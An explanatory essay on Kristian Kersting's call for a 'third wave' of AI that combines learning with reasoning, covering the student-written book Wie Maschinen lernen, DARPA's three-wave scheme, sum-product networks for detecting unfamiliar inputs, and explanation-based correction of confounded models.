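# Kristian Kersting's case for a third wave of AI, and the book Wie Maschinen lernen

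## What is Wie Maschinen lernen, and whose views does it contain?

Kristian Kersting, a German computer scientist, is a professor of AI and machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Since about 2019 he has argued that programs which only learn patterns from data are not enough, and that AI needs a "third wave" of systems that also reason, draw on knowledge and keep track of their own uncertainty. In October 2019 Springer published Kersting, Lampert and Rothkopf's *Wie Maschinen lernen* (How Machines Learn), a popular German-language introduction to machine learning. Kersting presented the book and his argument in the same lectures, so the two are easy to confuse, but students wrote the book and he only co-edited it.

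The three editors approach learning differently. Kersting headed the Machine Learning Lab in Darmstadt's computer science department when the book came out. Christoph Lampert leads a research group on computer vision and machine learning at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Constantin Rothkopf works at Darmstadt's Institute of Psychology and is the founding director of the university's Centre for Cognitive Science.

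The book grew out of "Artificial Intelligence – Facts, Opportunities and Risks", a lecture series that the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes (German Academic Scholarship Foundation) ran for its scholars over about two years. According to IST Austria's *Book release* (2019), 25 students met many times during the series, and the book presents the results of their discussions. Springer names 22 students as contributors. They divided the 30 chapters among themselves, usually working alone or in groups of two or three, and each chapter carries its authors' names. The chapter on decision trees, for example, contains the views of Jannik Kossen, Maike Elisa Müller and Max Ruckriegel. Kossen wrote or co-wrote eight of the first 17 chapters and Müller six, and Kersting later thanked these two in particular for taking the lead. In their joint foreword, the editors call AI probably the most exciting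 future technology of the time and regret that for many people it is still "a closed book".

Their stated aim was to help the public understand AI. Lampert told IST Austria that AI affects everybody, so everybody should be able to discuss it and help shape it. He also conceded that the risk of misuse grows as new methods develop. Matthias Kleiner, then president of the Leibniz Association, a group of German research institutes, wrote in a preface that he hoped for "less fear and less hysteria". The *Books* page of TU Darmstadt's Centre for Cognitive Science lists the intended readers as everyone from schoolchildren to decision-makers.

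The students wrote for that readership without formulas. They used 71 illustrations and a recurring character, Lisa, who encounters each topic in an everyday situation. Her friends include Max and a computer whizz named Constantin, which is also the first name of one of the editors. The chapters on the basics and the classical methods are each four to ten pages long.

Springer quotes two reviews of the book. The Austrian newspaper *Die Presse* found it fun and informative, and a useful factual basis for a partly overheated public debate. The trade magazine *IT Mittelstand* praised it for giving people who make decisions about digital technology a deeper understanding of the terms. (Springer dates this second review to February 2019, eight months before the book appeared, which is presumably a mistake.) Publishers choose flattering quotations, so these are weak evidence of what critics thought.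 Some years after publication, Springer's counter showed 553,000 accesses and 18 citations. The number of accesses doesn't show how many people read the book, but the ratio is about what one would expect if many people open it and few scholars need to cite it.

### The basic concepts, in the book's order

After an introduction, the students begin with algorithms. An algorithm is an unambiguous set of instructions that solves a class of problems in a finite number of steps. In *A Short History of Time*, a tutorial from the same year as the book, Kersting (2019) compares an algorithm to a recipe. He takes his definition of artificial intelligence from John McCarthy, who coined the term and defined it as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". That definition doesn't require a program to learn. A programmer can write every rule by hand, as many did for decades.

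Machine learning is the part of AI that replaces some of those handwritten rules with examples. Kersting uses the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's description of the field as the study of how to build programs that "automatically improve with experience". The experience is data, typically a table with a row for each object and a column for each feature, such as length or weight.

The book then introduces three kinds of task. Regression means predicting a number, such as the rent of a flat from its size. Classification means choosing one of several fixed categories, such as spam or not spam. In both, the training examples include the right answers. In clustering they don't, and the program only sorts the objects into groups whose members resemble one another. The rest of the book's long middle part covers individual methods in turn, including linear regression, decision trees, support vector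 machines and k-means. K-means is a clustering method that assigns each object to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes.

Kersting's tutorial includes a small classification problem that a simple method can solve. He lists the body and antenna lengths of ten insects, five grasshoppers and five bush-crickets, and asks which kind an eleventh insect is if its body length is 5.1 and its antenna length is 7.0. One such method is k-nearest neighbours, the subject of a chapter by Michael Neumann in the book. The program stores the examples, measures the distance from the new case to each of them, and chooses the most common class among the k closest. With k = 3, the closest examples in Kersting's table are a bush-cricket at distance 1.08, another bush-cricket at 1.53 and a grasshopper at 2.83, so the program classifies the new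 insect as a bush-cricket.

A neural network reaches its answer by another route. Its smallest unit, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For Kersting's insects a single unit is enough. Give both lengths a weight of 1 and set the threshold at 10: every grasshopper in the table then comes out at 8.2 or less and every bush-cricket at 12.7 or more, while the unknown insect scores 12.1 and so counts as a bush-cricket again. Nobody has to find such weights by hand. In the learning procedure that Kersting describes, the program classifies an example, leaves the weights alone if the answer is right, shifts them up or down if it is wrong, and goes on until the errors stop. Modern networks usually replace the hard threshold with a smooth function. A common one is the sigmoid,

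$$\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

where $a$ is the weighted sum minus the threshold. The output lies between 0 and 1, and people often read it as a probability.

In *Künstliche neuronale Netze*, the book's chapter on artificial neural networks (Hetzel and Wangelik, 2019), Lisa learns how they work for the sake of a concert. She is a metal fan and wants a program to identify the genre of the music. Constantin first explains the perceptron to her, then they look at how larger networks fit together, and finally they manage to separate pop from metal.

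Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, each processing the output of the one below. In an image classifier, the lower layers typically come to respond to edges and the higher ones to parts of objects. Kersting places deep learning within machine learning, machine learning within AI, and AI within computer science.

### The limits of learning from examples

Three chapters, among those on methods, cover ways learning can go wrong. Their topics are standard in statistics and can be explained with a few invented numbers.

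Kossen and Müller wrote the chapter on outliers, examples that lie far from the rest. Suppose apples cost one euro a kilo, and a program learns prices from five receipts, for one, two, three, four and five kilos. On the last receipt, the cashier typed 15 euros instead of 5. Linear regression picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, and squaring gives large errors disproportionate influence. The typo raises the line's slope from one euro a kilo to three, and the line predicts a price of minus one euro for one kilo.

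Kossen and Fabrizio Kuruc discuss the curse of dimensionality, a problem that arises when data has many features. Methods like k-nearest neighbours rely on finding stored examples close to the new case. If the examples are spread evenly over the range of one feature, a neighbourhood containing a tenth of them must span 10% of that range. With two features it must span 32% of each range, and with ten features 79%. The nearest neighbours are then hardly close to the new case, and the number of examples needed to keep them close grows exponentially with the number of features.

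Kossen and Müller also wrote the chapter on the bias-variance dilemma. For a prediction $\hat f(x)$ of a quantity whose true average value is $f(x)$, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big) + \sigma^2.$$

The first part is the squared bias, the error that remains on average because the model is too simple. The variance measures how much the prediction would change with a different set of training examples. The last part is noise that no model can remove. Reducing the bias tends to raise the variance, as the insect example shows. With k = 1, a single mislabelled specimen determines the answer for every new insect closest to it. With k = 10, all ten stored examples vote, so every new insect gets the same five-to-five tie.

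These problems all concern how well a model handles the kind of case it learned from. A different problem appears when the new case is of another kind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a k-nearest neighbours program stores the weights of four apples (150, 160, 170 and 180 grams) and four oranges (200, 210, 220 and 240 grams), and classifies new fruit with k = 3. The closest neighbours of a 192-gram fruit are two oranges and one apple, so the program classifies it as an orange by two votes out of three, which is sensible for a borderline case. If the new fruit is a four-kilogram melon, its closest neighbours are the oranges of 240, 220 and 210 grams, so the program classifies it as an orange by three votes out of three.

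So the melon gets a more confident label than the real borderline fruit. The program calculated that the nearest orange was 3,760 grams away, which should have raised a doubt, but it used the distances only to rank the neighbours and then discarded them. It also had only two possible answers, "apple" and "orange". Adding a thousand more apples and oranges to the data would not help, because the melon would still get three votes for "orange".

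Other methods in the book do no better here. Logistic regression puts a weighted sum through the sigmoid function above. A model that gives "orange" the probability $\sigma((w-190)/10)$ for a weight of $w$ grams gives the 192-gram fruit a suitably uncertain 55%. But it gives the melon a probability of being an orange that differs from 100% only after more than 160 decimal places. A neural network with the same function at its output can fail in the same way. We can patch this toy program by making it refuse to classify any fruit whose weight differs by more than, say, 50 grams from every stored example. It is much harder to define "too far away" for photographs or sentences, and models that recognise unfamiliar inputs are a large part of what Kersting asks for.

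### Ethics, safety and the third wave

The later part of Kersting and colleagues' book is about AI in society. According to Springer, the book covers questions of ethics and *Sicherheit*, a German word that means both safety and security. Springer's keywords for it include Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and became one of the best-known critics of handing human judgement over to computers. In the closing chapter, *Schlusswort* (Kossen, Müller and Natterer, 2019), Lisa and Max look back on what they have learned, from basic terms through methods to ethical aspects, and look forward to joining the debate about AI. The chapter's abstract gives no verdict on how dangerous AI is or how far anyone should trust it.

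Kersting was less reserved in his own talks. In *Moral Choice Machine*, a German talk on consumer protection, Kersting (2019) asked whether one can teach machines morality. He showed the book's cover as further reading directly after the nested diagram of AI, machine learning and deep learning, and again at the end with thanks to the students. In between he presented his own research with Rothkopf and others. Their program turns a question of the form "Should I …?" into a point on a kind of map of sentences, compares it with the points for "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not", and returns whichever answer is closer. In effect this is a nearest-neighbour classifier with two stored examples, and in this simple form it returns an answer to any question, however odd. Kersting's own conclusion, which is not in the students' chapters on ethics, was that machines can apparently take on our moral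 ideas, though much remains to be done.

The third wave also needs careful attribution. In the English tutorial, Kersting announces a third wave of AI systems that can reason and recognise new situations, and the book's cover appears just after these slides on the future of AI. He thanks Lampert and Rothkopf for some of the slides but doesn't mark which ones. Springer's description and keywords for the book don't mention waves of AI. One of the students may well touch on the idea somewhere in the 245 pages, but Kersting made the case for it in public, under his own name.

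## Why does Kersting say that learning from data is not enough?

Kersting's main reason is that systems trained on examples tend to fail when circumstances change even a little, while people mostly cope. He thinks people cope because they abstract from what they have learned, use general knowledge of the world and ask others when they are stuck. So he wants to combine learning with reasoning, which he presents as the third wave of AI.

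### The three waves

Two of Kersting's talks from 2019, *The Third Wave of AI* and *Deep machines that know when they do not know*, share a slide that dates "Handcrafted" to 1980, "Learning" to 2010 and "Human-like" to "soon". In the second talk, he added that data has great value but "is not everything".

He described the three waves at more length in *The Next Evolution of AI*, a 2021 article for Porsche Engineering Magazine. In the first wave, people programmed intelligent behaviour in advance. Expert systems, for example, worked through large numbers of if-then rules to give advice in one specialised area. In the second wave, programmers write only the learning algorithm, and the program develops its behaviour from data, so nobody has to foresee every case. This wave produced partly self-driving cars and speech recognition on phones. The third wave, which Kersting saw as just starting,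 would build on both. Its systems would use knowledge of the world, consult people when necessary and explain their decisions.

This scheme comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. John Launchbury, then head of the agency's Information Innovation Office, was presenting it by September 2016, when a blog post about it appeared, titled *three waves of ai* (2016). He explained it for general readers in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Tax software is one of his examples of the first wave. Lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program reasons well from the facts on a form, but it can't learn or make sense of a street scene. In 2004 DARPA held a desert race for self-driving cars, and no car got further than eight miles, because the vision systems kept confusing shadows with rocks. A year later five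 cars finished the course, which Launchbury credits to machine learning and probabilistic methods.

But he also calls second-wave systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable", and thinks they hardly reason. In his third wave, "contextual adaptation", systems build models to explain what they perceive. To recognise a handwritten digit, such a system would use a model of how the hand moves across the page, and might need one or two examples instead of 50,000.

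Kersting follows DARPA almost word for word. When DARPA (2018) announced a research campaign worth more than $2 billion, its director, Steven Walker, said he wanted machines to have "human-like communication and reasoning capabilities" and to notice unfamiliar situations and adjust to them. Kersting's slide defines the third wave in nearly the same words. In 2020 he again followed DARPA when he described systems that are "more than just tools". DARPA wrote on the web page for its *AI Next Campaign* that machines will work more as colleagues than as tools, and Kersting replaced "colleagues" with "partners". DARPA's wording is older, since University of Houston's *AI Next* repeated it in October 2018. The Porsche article doesn't mention DARPA.

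But Kersting doesn't share DARPA's goal of building systems that work alongside soldiers. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), a Science Media Center Germany press briefing, he said that, as far as he knew, TU Darmstadt did not want military research, and that he supported this position.

The dates vary from one version to the next:

| Version | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
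| DARPA, 2018 | handcrafted knowledge, from the 1960s | statistical learning, from the 1990s | contextual adaptation, still to come |
| Kersting's talks, 2019 | "Handcrafted", 1980 | "Learning", 2010 | "Human-like", "soon" |
| Kersting's article, 2021 | programmed behaviour, 1956 to the 1980s | learning from data, since the 1980s | just starting |

The years on Kersting's slide are probably high points rather than beginnings, since his article dates the start of the first wave to 1956. One of the 2019 talks also includes a "third wave of deep learning", which is narrower than the third wave of AI and which he thought was already under way. It places shallow networks in 1970, deep ones in 2010 and networks that compute probabilities "now".

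Kersting's treatment of Deep Blue is a bigger problem than the dates. In the 2021 article he lists IBM's chess computer among the best-known successes of learning from data. But Deep Blue was mainly a search program, which examined enormous numbers of positions and scored them with a formula its developers had largely built by hand. Launchbury puts chess programs in the first wave. The 2016 blog post also puts planning systems there, in which experts write down how a small world works and a general-purpose algorithm derives the behaviour. (Kersting also dates the victory over Garry Kasparov to 1996. Deep Blue won a game that year but lost the match, and won the rematch in 1997.) None of this refutes his argument about present systems, but if a search program counts as learning, it is hard to say what learning alone is missing.

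In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) use "third wave" more narrowly than Kersting, to mean neuro-symbolic AI. These systems combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which draws conclusions by applying explicit rules to explicit statements. Kersting sees this as one important development within the third wave, alongside probability models and better communication with people. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also object to equating symbolic AI with handwritten rules, because some programs learn their rules from data, and dividing AI's history into neat waves hides that work.

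### From narrow systems to hybrids

Kersting's argument starts from how specialised present AI systems are. In 2020 he wrote that they are typically very good at well-defined tasks, but often fail in modestly different circumstances unless someone retrains them extensively. In his view, even a self-driving car is a collection of separate, narrow subsystems. He borrowed an example from Scott Jones, in which a self-driving car's software is moved into a golf cart and would probably be useless without a lot of reprogramming and retraining. But anyone who can drive a car can get into a golf cart for the first time and drive it around the course. Kersting attributes this to abstraction, the ability to apply a solution to a similar but different problem. A person who had trouble could also describe it and ask for help.

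He took another example from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning. An image classifier may fail to recognise a school bus that has tipped over on a snowy road. Kersting adds that networks tend to mistake such a bus for a snowplough.

In his most developed example, you are driving through a German town and see a sign for 120 km/h. You know that the limit in built-up areas is 50, so you suspect that someone put the sign there by mistake or as a prank. According to Kersting, the AI of 2021 would read the sign correctly and conclude that the limit was 120. This is a thought experiment, since he names no actual system that did this, but it is plausible for a program that only reads signs.

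The sign example supports Kersting's remedy much better than the bus example does. In the sign example, the program perceives the scene correctly but lacks a piece of knowledge, which a rule can supply. In the bus example, the program has already labelled the bus a snowplough, so a rule about buses doesn't help. At best, another rule could flag the scene as odd.

Kersting had already made the case for hybrid systems in *Maschinelles und Tiefes Lernen*, a 2019 white paper he wrote with the machine learning researcher Volker Tresp. They write that there is no AI without machine learning, but also no AI based on machine learning alone. The first half is too strong if they mean it as a definition, because the expert systems of the first wave did not learn. It makes more sense as a claim about the most capable systems. They offer two pieces of evidence for the second half.

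One is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its neural networks pick out promising moves and estimate which side is winning. A tree search, a classical AI method, then explores how the game could continue after each of those moves, using rules of Go that people programmed in. AlphaGo is therefore a hybrid, and a very successful one, but it lacks the abilities that Kersting wants from the third wave. It plays a board game with fixed rules, so it never has to deal with anything like a misplaced road sign. Kersting lists AlphaGo as a second-wave success in the 2021 article, as did Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, in the slides for *Powerful But Limited*.

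The other piece of evidence is the Allen AI Science Challenge, in which programs answered multiple-choice science questions at middle-school level. All the winners used machine learning, but none matched a competent pupil, and according to Kersting and Tresp all of them argued that this would take "deeper" thinking and reasoning. This evidence went out of date that same year. In September 2019, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that their program Aristo had correctly answered 91.6% of the non-diagram questions on an eighth-grade exam, compared with 59.3% for the best program of 2016.

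Aristo was a hybrid too, with eight components, some of which reasoned explicitly. But the two components built on language models accounted for most of its success. Clark and colleagues examined 30 of its errors. In 17 of them, the program had found no text that supported the right answer, and there were only four in which it had found good support and still chosen wrongly. So on this test, better learning from text closed most of the gap, and many of the remaining errors came from missing knowledge rather than faulty reasoning.

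### The road sign, step by step

Kersting wants AI systems that combine "low-level perception" with "high-level reasoning", put each decision in context and communicate it as a person would. These systems would use neural networks, probability models and logic. His article doesn't contain a worked design, but the road sign example shows what each part could do.

First, a neural network turns the camera image into a symbol, "speed limit 120". Next, a probability model weighs the possible explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100,000 places in towns has a genuine 120 sign, and 1 in 10,000 has a misplaced one. A million such places then contain 10 genuine signs and 100 misplaced ones. If the network reads every sign correctly,

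$$P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{120 sign in a town})=\frac{0.00001}{0.00001+0.0001}=\frac{1}{11}\approx 9\%.$$

A better camera wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the system reads every sign correctly. Context changes the result. On a motorway where, say, one place in ten has a genuine 120 sign and misplaced ones are as rare as in town, the same image shows a genuine sign 99.9% of the time.

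Logic supplies the rule that the limit in built-up areas is 50 and shows that the sign conflicts with it. If the program treated this rule as absolute, it would reject every 120 sign in a town. It would be right ten times out of eleven, but it could never recognise an exception, such as an urban expressway with a higher limit. If the program uses probabilities, further evidence can still change its estimate. Suppose the surrounding cars are driving at about 50, and that this happens at nine in ten misplaced signs but only one in ten genuine ones (these figures are also invented). The odds against the sign being genuine then rise from 10:1 to 90:1, and the probability that it is genuine falls to about 1%.

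Finally, the car can ask its passenger. Asking makes sense when answering takes little effort and a mistake would be dangerous, and the car can stay at 50 while it waits.

Kersting compares this division of labour to the distinction the psychologist Daniel Kahneman makes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* between quick, instinctive thinking and slower, deliberate thinking. Neural networks and probability models correspond to the fast system, and program logic corresponds to the slow one. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb point out that AI researchers have drawn this parallel many times, and quote Kahneman's remark at a 2020 conference that the slow system "does involve certain manipulation of symbols".

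I think the picture is useful for explaining the design but is a weak argument for it.

Even if people think in two modes, it doesn't follow that a machine needs two kinds of machinery. The probability models also seem to be wrongly grouped with quick thinking. The sign calculation depends on how common genuine and misplaced signs are, and Kahneman's own experiments showed that people's quick judgements tend to neglect this kind of information.

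Researchers have since built small systems along these lines. In *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025), software converts a vision model's output into facts about nearby cars and junctions, and rules in the logic language Prolog check whether those facts are consistent. For instance, if the other cars behave as though the light were red, the rules can correct a vision model that missed the light. The logic program identified traffic lights more accurately than the vision model alone, but the test data came from only two recordings, each a couple of minutes long.

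*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to broken traffic lights and unexpected obstacles, and proposes running the logic only when the vision model is uncertain. This saves computation, but it wouldn't catch Kersting's sign. Nothing about reading "120" correctly would make the vision model uncertain, so the logic would never run.

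### Do the failures show a limit of learning?

Researchers have tested the example of the overturned bus most. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed 3D models of 30 objects, including a school bus, in random positions and ran the images through Inception-v3, a well-known image classifier. For the median object, the classifier was right about 3% of the time. A rotation of as little as eight degrees could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Adding odd poses to the training data didn't help the network much with new objects of the same kinds.

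Later networks did better. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 of them, and all still did worse on unusual poses, with an average drop in accuracy of 29.5%. The type of network and the training method made little difference, but very large training sets helped. The best network, trained on 300 million images, lost only 14.5%, but networks trained on 3.6 billion images did no better.

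*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) then tested models and people on choosing between two labels for each image. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time scored 98.9% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%. The best network built only for vision scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%, and the scores of the Claude and GPT-4 models also dropped sharply. Choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among a thousand, so these scores can't be compared directly with the 3% from 2018. Still, within about three years of Kersting's article, one learned model nearly matched people on this kind of problem. The prompt asked for an answer of one or two words, so Gemini didn't write out any reasoning first.

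Another result from the same experiment fits Kersting's view better. When people saw an image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to roughly the level of the networks. People seem to need extra processing to recognise an object in a strange pose, as one would expect if a slower system helps the fast one.

At least some recent models still have difficulty with road signs. *From Steering to Pedalling* (2026) uses scenes from a cyclist's point of view to test models that take both images and text. The models misinterpreted signs, matched them to the wrong lane, or relied on an irrelevant sign and overlooked the one that applied. Prompting three fairly small models to reason step by step made them slightly worse, by 0.9% to 4% on average. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), models often gave confident driving advice when they had no image.

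These results show that the problem persists, but not that learning can't solve it. In principle, a purely learned system could handle the 120 sign. Given the location of every sign and a record of which ones were genuine, it could arrive at the 9% by counting. But with the invented figures above, the training data would have to cover about a million places to include 100 misplaced 120 signs, and developers would have to do the same for every other oddity on the road. Using a sentence from the highway code would take much less work. Kersting made a similar point in the 2021 press briefing, saying that connecting models like GPT-3 to knowledge of the world would reduce the amount of data they need. Walker had gone further in 2018, calling it "ultimately impossible" to cover every eventuality in training.

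Learning from rare examples takes a lot of resources, which is a good reason to give machines that knowledge directly. It is a weaker reason to insist on logic, because the highway code is itself a text, and a model trained on enough text could learn the 50 km/h limit without anyone encoding it as a logical rule.

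## What would make such a system worthy of trust?

Kersting thinks a trustworthy system should know when it doesn't know, explain its decisions, and let people correct it. On his 2019 slides, the first of these falls under systems that reason and "know when they don't know", and the other two under responsible systems that explain their decisions and "co-evolve with the humans". He also wants open systems that experts in other fields can easily build and understand. Researchers in his group have tested all three conditions for trust, and the results are more mixed than the slides suggest.

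### Recognising unfamiliar input

The four-kilogram melon that simple classifiers took for an orange shows why the first condition is hard to meet. Those programs estimate only $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of a label $Y$ given an input $X$. Whatever the input, the probabilities of the known labels must add up to 1:

$$P(\text{apple}\mid X)+P(\text{orange}\mid X)=1.$$

A program with only the labels "apple" and "orange" has to divide its confidence between them, even when it is shown a melon. If it rates "apple" very unlikely, it has to rate "orange" very likely. At best it could split its confidence evenly, but it would do the same for a fruit that looks partly like an apple and partly like an orange. Developers could add a third label, "something else", but they would then need examples of everything else.

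A model of the joint probability $P(X,Y)$ covers the inputs as well as the labels. Adding up over the labels gives the probability of the input itself:

$$P(X)=\sum_y P(X\mid y)\,P(y).$$

Suppose a model treats apples and oranges as equally common and describes their weights with bell curves centered at 165 and 217.5 grams, each with a standard deviation of 15 grams. A typical apple has a $P(X)$ of about 0.013 per gram, and the borderline fruit of 192 grams still has 0.006. The melon's $P(X)$ has more than 13,000 zeros after the decimal point. A program can refuse to answer when $P(X)$ is too small.

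But the number only helps if the program uses it. The model computes $P(Y\mid X)$ by dividing the joint probability by $P(X)$, which removes the warning. When it is used only to predict the label, this model too is practically certain that the melon is an orange.

### Sum-product networks

Two bell curves are enough to model a single weight. But an image has hundreds of pixels that depend on one another, and exact calculations with a model of all the pixels together usually take far too long. In a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, finding the probability that one pixel is black could mean adding up $2^{783}$ terms, one for each combination of values the other pixels can take.

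Kersting's preferred solution is the sum-product network, a layered model built from weighted sums and products. Its bottom nodes are simple probability distributions, typically over one variable each. Product nodes multiply the values below them, and sum nodes take a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. The parts joined by a product must cover different variables, while those joined by a sum must cover the same ones.

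Take two yes-or-no features of a fruit, whether it is heavy ($H$) and whether its skin is orange ($O$). A small network could mix two groups of fruit. Group A has a weight of 0.7, and 20% of it is heavy and 10% orange-skinned. Group B has a weight of 0.3, with 90% heavy and 80% orange-skinned. The joint probability of a heavy, orange-skinned fruit is

$$P(H,O)=0.7\times0.2\times0.1+0.3\times0.9\times0.8=0.23.$$

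For the marginal probability that a fruit is heavy, whatever its colour, we replace the colour factors with 1:

$$P(H)=0.7\times0.2\times1+0.3\times0.9\times1=0.41.$$

Dividing one by the other shows that 56% of heavy fruits have orange skin. Each calculation takes a single pass through the network. The same method works for an image with any number of missing pixels, and the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

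### Do these networks know when they don't know?

In *Random Sum-Product Networks* (2019), Peharz, Vergari and colleagues report the experiment that Kersting shows in his talks. They generated the network's structure at random and trained it to classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Then they continued training with an objective that rewarded both correct labels and a high $P(X)$ for the training images. The resulting network classified 97.6% of the test digits correctly, slightly below the 98.3% achieved by the best network trained on labels alone. When they deleted more than 60% of the pixels, it did far better than an ordinary neural network. But a sum-product network took about a minute for each pass through the training data, while a neural network of the same size took little more than a second.

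For the main test, the researchers gave the network images from two other collections, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and SEMEION (other handwritten digits), converted to the same size and to greyscale. Every SEMEION image had a lower $P(X)$ than every MNIST test image, and the values for SVHN and MNIST overlapped by less than 1%. When the researchers added up a neural network's outputs in the corresponding way, the values for the three collections overlapped heavily. Kersting writes on his slide about this result that sum-product networks know when they do not know "by design".

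The method also flagged odd digits within MNIST. Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018) reported in *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*, an earlier version of the work, that they couldn't read two of the flagged digits. But a low $P(X)$ means only that the input is unusual, and the program's answer may still be right. SEMEION also contains handwritten digits, and a user might well want the program to read them.

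"By design" is also too strong, because a model's $P(X)$ can be wrong. Other researchers had found that several kinds of deep generative model gave some unfamiliar images a higher probability than images like those in their training data. Peharz and colleagues repeated two of these tests, and their networks didn't have this problem, but the probabilities for the two kinds of image overlapped somewhat more when the networks were trained on colour photographs of objects and tested on house numbers.

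Four years later, Kersting's group contradicted the general claim. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (2023), Ventola, Braun, Kersting and colleagues concluded that probabilistic circuits, the family that includes sum-product networks, "don't know what they don't know". They trained a network on SVHN house numbers and tested it on three collections of photographs of objects and scenes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the house numbers, the network flagged only 24% of the images in the scene collection LSUN as unfamiliar.

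Their remedy builds on dropout, switching off parts of a model at random and seeing how much the answer changes. In the fruit example, suppose each of the two groups has a 10% chance of dropping out. The joint probability of 0.23 falls to 0.216 without group A, to 0.014 without group B and to zero without either. On average it is 0.207, with a standard deviation of 0.065. A wide spread indicates that the answer depends on a few parts of the model and deserves less confidence.

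With a neural network, researchers estimate this spread by running the model many times. In a sum-product network they can calculate it in one pass. For a sum node $S$ whose children $N_i$ vary independently,

$$\mathrm{Var}[S]=q\sum_i w_i^2\big(\mathrm{Var}[N_i]+p\,E[N_i]^2\big),$$

where $w_i$ are the weights, $p$ is the probability of dropping out and $q=1-p$. The formula gives the same 0.065 for the fruit, after taking the square root. Ventola and colleagues call the method tractable dropout inference, and scored how much of the unfamiliar data each model rejected, averaged over all thresholds:

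| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-product network | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Sum-product network with the remedy | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Simple neural network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Simple neural network with 100 dropout runs | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |

The plain sum-product network did worse than a plain neural network. The remedy more than doubled its score, but a neural network with repeated dropout was still better on two of the three collections. These scores don't penalise false alarms, so a model that rejected everything would score very well. At one reasonable threshold, the improved network wrongly rejected 13.2% of the house numbers and wrongly accepted 10.2% of the LSUN images. That is a large improvement, but a car that missed one strange scene in ten would still be dangerous.

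The two studies contradict each other less directly than their wording suggests, because they used different measures. The 2019 study looked at $P(X)$, while the 2023 study looked at how evenly $P(Y\mid X)$ was spread over the labels. The melon example shows that the first measure can give a clear warning when the second gives none. Ventola and colleagues didn't test whether $P(X)$ would have caught the LSUN images. Still, if a joint model's uncertainty is reliable only when its developers train it in a certain way and check the right number, the model's design alone doesn't make it reliable.

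### Explanation and correction

Kersting and Tresp write in their white paper that explanations from AI systems aren't always necessary, since people use deep networks precisely to find patterns that no human would discover. But for ethical, legal and social reasons, they consider understandable explanations and reliable behaviour essential in some fields, such as medicine, and for some tasks, such as recommending a therapy.

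Explanations can also show that a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The cause is often a confounder, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. In another 2019 talk, *Overcoming the Reproducibility Crisis in Sciences using AI?*, Kersting proposed that users tell a system when it is "right for the wrong reasons" so that it can change its behaviour.

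*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) first shows why common explanations aren't enough for this. It uses a version of MNIST in which each digit has its own colour during training, but the colours are mixed up in the test images. An ordinary image network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images. When it mistook a zero in the colour of the nines for a nine, a heat map of the important pixels correctly highlighted the zero, but couldn't show that the network had relied on its colour instead of its shape.

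They then built a harder test, CLEVR-Hans, from computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In the three-class version, an image belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is grey in all the training and validation images of this class, but its colour is random in the test images. Images in the second class contain a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal too during training. The third class has no confounder.

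Their neuro-symbolic model has two parts. One turns the image into a table of objects with their positions, shapes, sizes, materials and colours, and the other predicts the class from the table. A standard method then scores how much each entry in the table contributed to the prediction, and the user marks which entries should matter. During further training, the model pays a penalty for any difference between its scores and the user's marks. These are the accuracies for the three-class version:

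| Model | Validation images (confounded) | Test images (not confounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network, heat maps corrected | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Neuro-symbolic model, explanations corrected | 100.0% | 91.3% |

The neuro-symbolic model learned the wrong cue despite using symbols, and its accuracy also fell by 17 percentage points on the test images. But the symbols made it possible to correct the mistake. On a seven-class version, correction raised the model's test accuracy from 91.0% to 95.0%, while correcting the heat maps raised the image network's accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

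Stammer and colleagues also tried a single general rule, that the colour grey should never matter. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so average accuracy on the other two must have dropped from about 96% to 83%. The rule apparently fixed one error and introduced others, though the results varied a lot between runs.

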